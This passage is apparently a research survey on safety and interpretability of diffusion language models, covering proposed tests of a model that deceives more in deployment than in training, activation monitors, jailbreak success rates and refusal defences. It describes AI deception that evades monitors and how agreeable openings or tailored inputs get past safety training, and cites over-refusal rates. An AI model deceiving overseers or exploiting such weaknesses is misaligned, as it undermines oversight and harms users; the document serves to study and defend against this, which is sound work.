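A model that recommended the tea in 40% of real conversations and 5% of training conversations would have a gap $g$ of 35 percentage points. The researchers would measure $g$ for Gemma 4, for DiffusionGemma generating text by diffusion, and for DiffusionGemma generating text from left to right with the same weights. They would also use monitors to look for the strategy in the finished text, in a record of the denoising steps, and in the activations.

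If the gap were larger when the model generated text by diffusion than when the same weights generated it left to right, the extra passes would be helping the model reach the deceptive conclusion. If the gaps were equal but monitors detected less deception in the finished text from diffusion, diffusion would be affecting how well the deception is concealed. If monitors could detect the rest by reading the record of the denoising steps, saving that record would be enough to restore oversight. If the gaps and detection rates were both equal, that would suggest that this kind of deception doesn't depend on the order of generation.

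Some of the replies would have to be short enough to fit on one canvas, where the two methods differ most, and the researchers would have to match the replies' lengths because of the problem Rao and colleagues found. At the usual statistical standards, telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes about 700 replies in each set-up, which a model this fast could generate quickly.

This would show how diffusion affects deception once a model has a reason to deceive, but not how often ordinary training creates such a reason. To learn that, researchers would have to train diffusion and autoregressive models from scratch on the same data and rewards, which would cost far more.

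### Reading activations

A monitor that reads activations might catch deception that leaves no trace in the text. In the study that reported the palindrome example, three tools for this kind of monitoring all largely worked when moved from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma.

They first tried probes on 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait. For most concepts, they trained a probe on up to 1,024 examples and tested it on 256 others. They scored the probes by how often a random positive example ranked above a random negative one. Probes trained on Gemma 4's activations mostly kept their accuracy on DiffusionGemma's, even though the two networks' activations for the same text became less alike in later layers. A probe uses only one direction in the activations, so the rest can change a lot without affecting it.

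Probes trained directly on DiffusionGemma did slightly better when it used two-way attention. Two-way attention may organise the concepts more clearly, but the improvement could also come from DiffusionGemma having had more training than Gemma 4.

The second tool was steering, which tests whether a direction in the activations affects what a model writes. For each of 11 concepts, including happiness, the researchers computed

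$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

where $\bar{h}_{+}$ is the average activation on texts that express the concept and $\bar{h}_{-}$ is the average on texts that express its opposite. They added $v$ to the activations in one run and subtracted it in another. A judge who didn't know which text was which then had to pick the one with more of the concept. Directions from Gemma 4 largely had the intended effect on DiffusionGemma.

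The third was the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely later on:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U J h)$$

$J$ is a table of how strongly each number in the activation affects each number in the last layer, averaged over ordinary text, and $W_U$ turns the result into scores for words. The researchers checked how often the lens ranked an expected intermediate idea among its top 20 words. In a poetry task, it detected the rhyme a line in advance in both models. Engels and colleagues got weaker results from the simpler logit lens, which leaves out $J$, when they applied it to DiffusionGemma's middle layers.

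Two-way attention changes which positions a monitor has to check. On some problems, the lens showed a number at an earlier position than the one where the number appears, which is possible because each position can use information from the rest of the canvas.

The tools built for autoregressive models probably transfer to DiffusionGemma because it started from Gemma 4. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the best direction for changing refusals in a masked diffusion model had no effect in an autoregressive one. Monitors built for autoregressive models might therefore need to be completely retrained for a diffusion model that didn't start from an autoregressive one.

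Retraining sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models seems feasible. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally ones that people can name. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Dream and LLaDA. One language model described what each feature responded to, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. By this test, many features had understandable meanings.

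The features were also useful for steering. *DLM-Scope* compared Dream with Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model Dream started from, using a score that combines how much of the intended concept appeared with any change in fluency. Higher scores are better.

| Layer | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B (better of two dictionaries) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
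| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Dream's advantage was largest in the deepest layers. Part of this advantage may come from repetition, because the researchers pushed Dream's activations at every position in each of 30 denoising steps.

Dictionaries trained on the pretrained version of Dream also worked on the version trained to follow instructions, except in the deepest layer tested. A developer could therefore reuse much of a monitor after further training, but would have to recheck the last layers. A monitor that takes only one reading could also miss some changes during sampling. When Dream filled in the positions it was most confident about first, the features at a masked position changed most in the early steps and then settled, while those in deep layers kept changing even after the sampler had filled the position.

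None of these tests involved detecting deception. A probe that detects clickbait in someone else's text may not detect when the model itself is misleading its reader. The model organisms proposed above would provide examples of deception for training a deception probe on Gemma 4 and then testing it on DiffusionGemma.

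## Refusals and safety training

Safety training in autoregressive models mostly affects the first few words of a reply. This works in normal use because the model writes those words first and can't revise them. In masked diffusion models, the tokens fixed in the first denoising steps have a similar influence, wherever they are in the text. Diffusion models often resist attacks designed for autoregressive models, but it is unclear how much of that resistance comes from diffusion, because nearly all the tests use small research models whose safety training differs from that of the chatbots they are compared with.

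### A few tokens deep

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests by showing them examples of refusals and rewarding them for refusing. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that this training is shallow. According to *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026), they argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest largely unchanged.

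The chain rule shows why shallow training can work and why it is fragile. Split a reply into an opening $o$ and the rest, $r$:

$$p(o, r \mid \text{request}) = p(o \mid \text{request}) \times p(r \mid o, \text{request})$$

Suppose that a model without safety training opens by agreeing to 95% of dangerous requests, and that 90% of the replies that open this way turn out harmful. Safety training cuts the agreeable openings to 2%, so harmful replies fall from about 86% to just under 2%. But a reply that opens by agreeing is still harmful 90% of the time, because the model never learned to stop partway.

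The argument relies on the model writing the opening of a reply first and leaving it unchanged. The weakness persists in autoregressive models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open models and eight commercial ones, still identifies a safety risk in features that let users set the start of a reply.

### Early steps instead of early words

When a masked diffusion model starts a reply, the network predicts every position at once, so it can lean towards refusing before the sampler has fixed a single word. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, measured this with a ratio:

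$$R_0 = \frac{\sum_i P_{\text{refuse},i}}{\sum_i P_{\text{comply},i}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the total probability that the network gives to 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", across all the blank positions. The denominator is the same total for 32 tokens such as "sure" and "here". The ratio was 5 to 11 times as high for harmful requests as for harmless ones. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 86% of the time in LLaDA and 90% of the time in Dream, so the pattern appears with and without a warm start.

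A model that leans towards refusal early on may still not refuse. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), a refusal token was the network's top candidate at some point in all of LLaDA's safe replies, but also in 98% of its unsafe ones. The refusal signal lasted much longer in the safe replies, while in the unsafe ones other continuations replaced it as the top candidate before the sampler had fixed a refusal.

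Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, found that tokens agreeing to a harmful request suppress later refusals if they appear early in denoising, much as opening with agreement does in an autoregressive model. *DiffuGuard* also reports that the safety of the finished reply depends largely on the safety of the tokens fixed early in sampling.

In practice, the early steps tend to fill in the early words. Xie and colleagues had LLaDA write 128-token replies in 32 steps, and the average position of the newly filled tokens rose almost linearly from the start of the reply to the end. Dream and the text-and-image diffusion model MMaDA also tended to write from left to right.

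DiffusionGemma should be less bound by its early steps because it can revise tokens within a canvas. But if it complies with a dangerous request in the first canvas of a long reply, it has to continue from that text in later canvases, much as an autoregressive model has to continue from its opening.

### The sampler's share

The same weights can behave differently under different samplers, and this seems true of refusals too. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of generating text and tracks the internal states related to refusal at each step. The paper concludes that the sampling method plays a central role in safety, separate from what the network has learned to represent.

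They also found that harmful replies can involve "incomplete internal recovery", in which the internal state moves back towards refusal but the text does not show it. A detector based on these internal states also worked on types of attack it had not been built for. It added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defences use.

The sampler could affect safety. *DiffuGuard* found that the usual rule, which keeps the network's most confident predictions, was biased towards harmful text.

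Published refusal rates for LLaDA also vary a lot. Yamabe and Sakuma gave LLaDA 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without trying to get around its training, and judged 2% of the replies harmful. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) got 15% on the same benchmark in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*. One study filled one token per step and the other filled four, but they also judged the replies differently, so the sampler may not be the cause of the difference.

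### Whether denoising favours safe text

He and colleagues argue that denoising itself tends to remove unsafe text. They define $D(x_t)$ as the probability that text drawn at step $t$ is unsafe, counting steps down to 0, and assume that each step reduces it by some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1:

$$D(x_{t-1}) \le \alpha_t\, D(x_t)$$

Small differences in this factor matter a lot over many steps. If $D$ starts at 80%, a factor of 0.9 reduces it to under 3% after 32 steps, while a factor of 0.99 leaves it at 58%.

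To estimate $D$, He and colleagues drew several texts at each step and measured the share that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. They tested LLaDA 1.5 on 100 harmful requests that an automated attack had modified, and this share fell as denoising went on. Early drafts sometimes contained "Sure" even when the final reply was a refusal.

This is suggestive, but the steady reduction is an assumption, and the measurement behind it is crude. Text drawn in the first few steps is often jumbled, so it may lack an intact refusal phrase even if the model is already on course to refuse. Keyword checks also exaggerate failures. When He and colleagues gave LLaDA the requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, directly, a keyword check counted 53% of the replies as failures, while a model that judged their content counted 22%.

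The same automated attack succeeded 16% of the time on LLaDA 1.5, compared with about 50% on the autoregressive Llama 3 8B in another study. However, He and colleagues made LLaDA 1.5 generate text from left to right in that test, so its ability to fill positions in any order can't explain the lower figure. Three other automated attacks also did worse on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

In Xie and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, eight attacks designed for ordinary chatbots succeeded 74% of the time, on average, against unmodified LLaDA. One of them succeeded 79% of the time, while a closely related method succeeded 33% of the time in He and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. Any natural resistance therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers run and judge the attacks. Researchers have also defeated this resistance, and some of the defences built for diffusion models, with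 inputs tailored to how these models generate text.

### Training the middle of the reply

Xie and colleagues found that the middle of a LLaDA reply affects safety more than the opening, which is possible because attention runs in both directions. When a reply opened by agreeing, LLaDA often went back to refusing soon afterwards. The middle was also harder to control from the prompt. Prompts optimised to dictate the opening succeeded 33% of the time, while those optimised to dictate the middle succeeded 2% of the time.

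Their defence, MOSA, trains the model to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. Each training step uses a refusal $s^+$, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", and a harmful continuation $s^-$. The program tries each sentence at every place in that window and keeps its best score:

$$R = \max_k \sum_j \log p_{k+j-1}(s^+_j) - \max_k \sum_j \log p_{k+j-1}(s^-_j)$$

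Here $p_i(s)$ is the probability of token $s$ at position $i$. If the refusal's best score is −5 and the harmful continuation's is −12, the reward is 7. A penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions. Each refusal finishes with a token that ends the reply, so the model can't continue for long even if it starts to comply.

Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two processors. For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained another copy in the same way but placed the refusal at the beginning.

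| | Original LLaDA | Opening trained | Middle trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AdvBench (average of eight) | 73% | 30% | 7% |
| Attack success, HarmBench (average of eight) | 74% | 30% | 8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.8 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.4 | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 29.6 | 30.4 |

The last two columns give the most useful comparison, because they differ only in the trained position. The loss of ability is small, but none of these three benchmarks measures whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests, which is a more likely side effect of training only on harmful ones. MOSA also works partly by making replies incoherent, because in some cases the model began to comply and then reached its own refusal in the middle of the reply. MOSA was least effective against requests that disguised their purpose.

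### Training from unfinished drafts

Yamabe and Sakuma object that MOSA, like standard safety training, always starts from a blank canvas. A draft $x_t$ that already contains agreeable tokens is more likely to end in a harmful reply than a blank one is:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_t) > p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{blank})$$

Training that makes a masked model less likely to produce a harmful reply from a fully masked start need not make it less likely to do so from a draft that already contains harmful tokens. Next-token predictors have the same shallow-training problem when a partly written reply is already harmful. Recovery Alignment puts harmful tokens into a draft and rewards the model for turning it into a safe reply. In tests, it made three masked models more resistant to attacks, with no clear loss of ability on eleven benchmarks.

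*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the end-of-text token wherever harmful content appears. It masks the training texts at random, so the model learns to do this at any position and at any stage of denoising. The training cut the success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models from over 80% to 1.3% for LLaDA and to zero for Dream. A program can also monitor the probability of the end token and stop a harmful reply up to 19.3 times sooner than otherwise. However, the model might cut off a legitimate answer, such as one about poisons in a medical setting.

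Neither method requires diffusion in principle. A developer could also train an autoregressive model to refuse after an agreeable opening. How deep safety training goes depends largely on which unfinished replies the training includes. A diffusion model has many more kinds of unfinished reply than an autoregressive model.

### Defences without retraining

Since every denoising step predicts the whole canvas, a developer can also adjust those predictions directly. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, push them away from a collection of unsafe texts:

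$$p_{\text{safe}} = p_{\text{model}} + \beta\,(p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{unsafe}})$$

If a word has a probability of 30% under the model and 80% under the unsafe texts that best match the current draft, and $\beta$ is 0.2, the adjustment lowers the word's probability to 20%. The benefit levels off at about 500 to 1,000 unsafe examples. The adjustment has to be strong in the early steps and then weaken, or the quality of the text suffers. Yusuf and colleagues report far fewer unsafe outputs, with quality and fluency preserved.

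Other defences examine the masked positions before the model generates any text. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaDA's internal states at these positions, and cut the average success rate of attacks from 63.3% to 3.3%. Bach and colleagues' ratio also works at this stage, but some attacks disguise the request well enough to evade it, so the researchers added two measures of how quickly the predictions change during denoising. In their tests of known attacks, every version of an attack that evaded all three measures failed to produce harmful text.

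Defences that don't retrain the model can also cause serious over-refusal. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA had an over-refusal rate of 84.6% on one test when given a reminder to behave responsibly, compared with 17.6% under *DiffuGuard*'s defence, which changes the sampler instead. *DiffuGuard* itself reports that this defence cut the success rate of attacks from 47.9% to 14.7%.

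### What small models can show

Bach and colleagues note that only a handful of diffusion models are available for this research, mainly versions of LLaDA and Dream. These have 7 or 8 billion parameters and appear to have had much less safety training than commercial chatbots. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, MMaDA gave harmful replies to about 80% of dangerous requests without any attack, compared with 2% for LLaDA. Both are masked diffusion models, so the difference most likely comes from their training.

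Autoregressive models also differ widely in safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that the three safest of its 32 open models were all reasoning models, and that later training and distillation can erode safety. A comparison between LLaDA and GPT-4o therefore mixes the effect of diffusion with differences in size, ability and training.

These differences can bias the comparison either way. Weak safety training makes a diffusion model look more dangerous than its method of generation warrants, and makes any new defence look more impressive. But a small model may fail to follow a complicated prompt, or give an answer too poor to count as harmful. Both failures lower the success rate of attacks and make the model look safer.

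A fairer test would compare DiffusionGemma's refusal rates in its diffusion and left-to-right modes with each other and with Gemma 4's.
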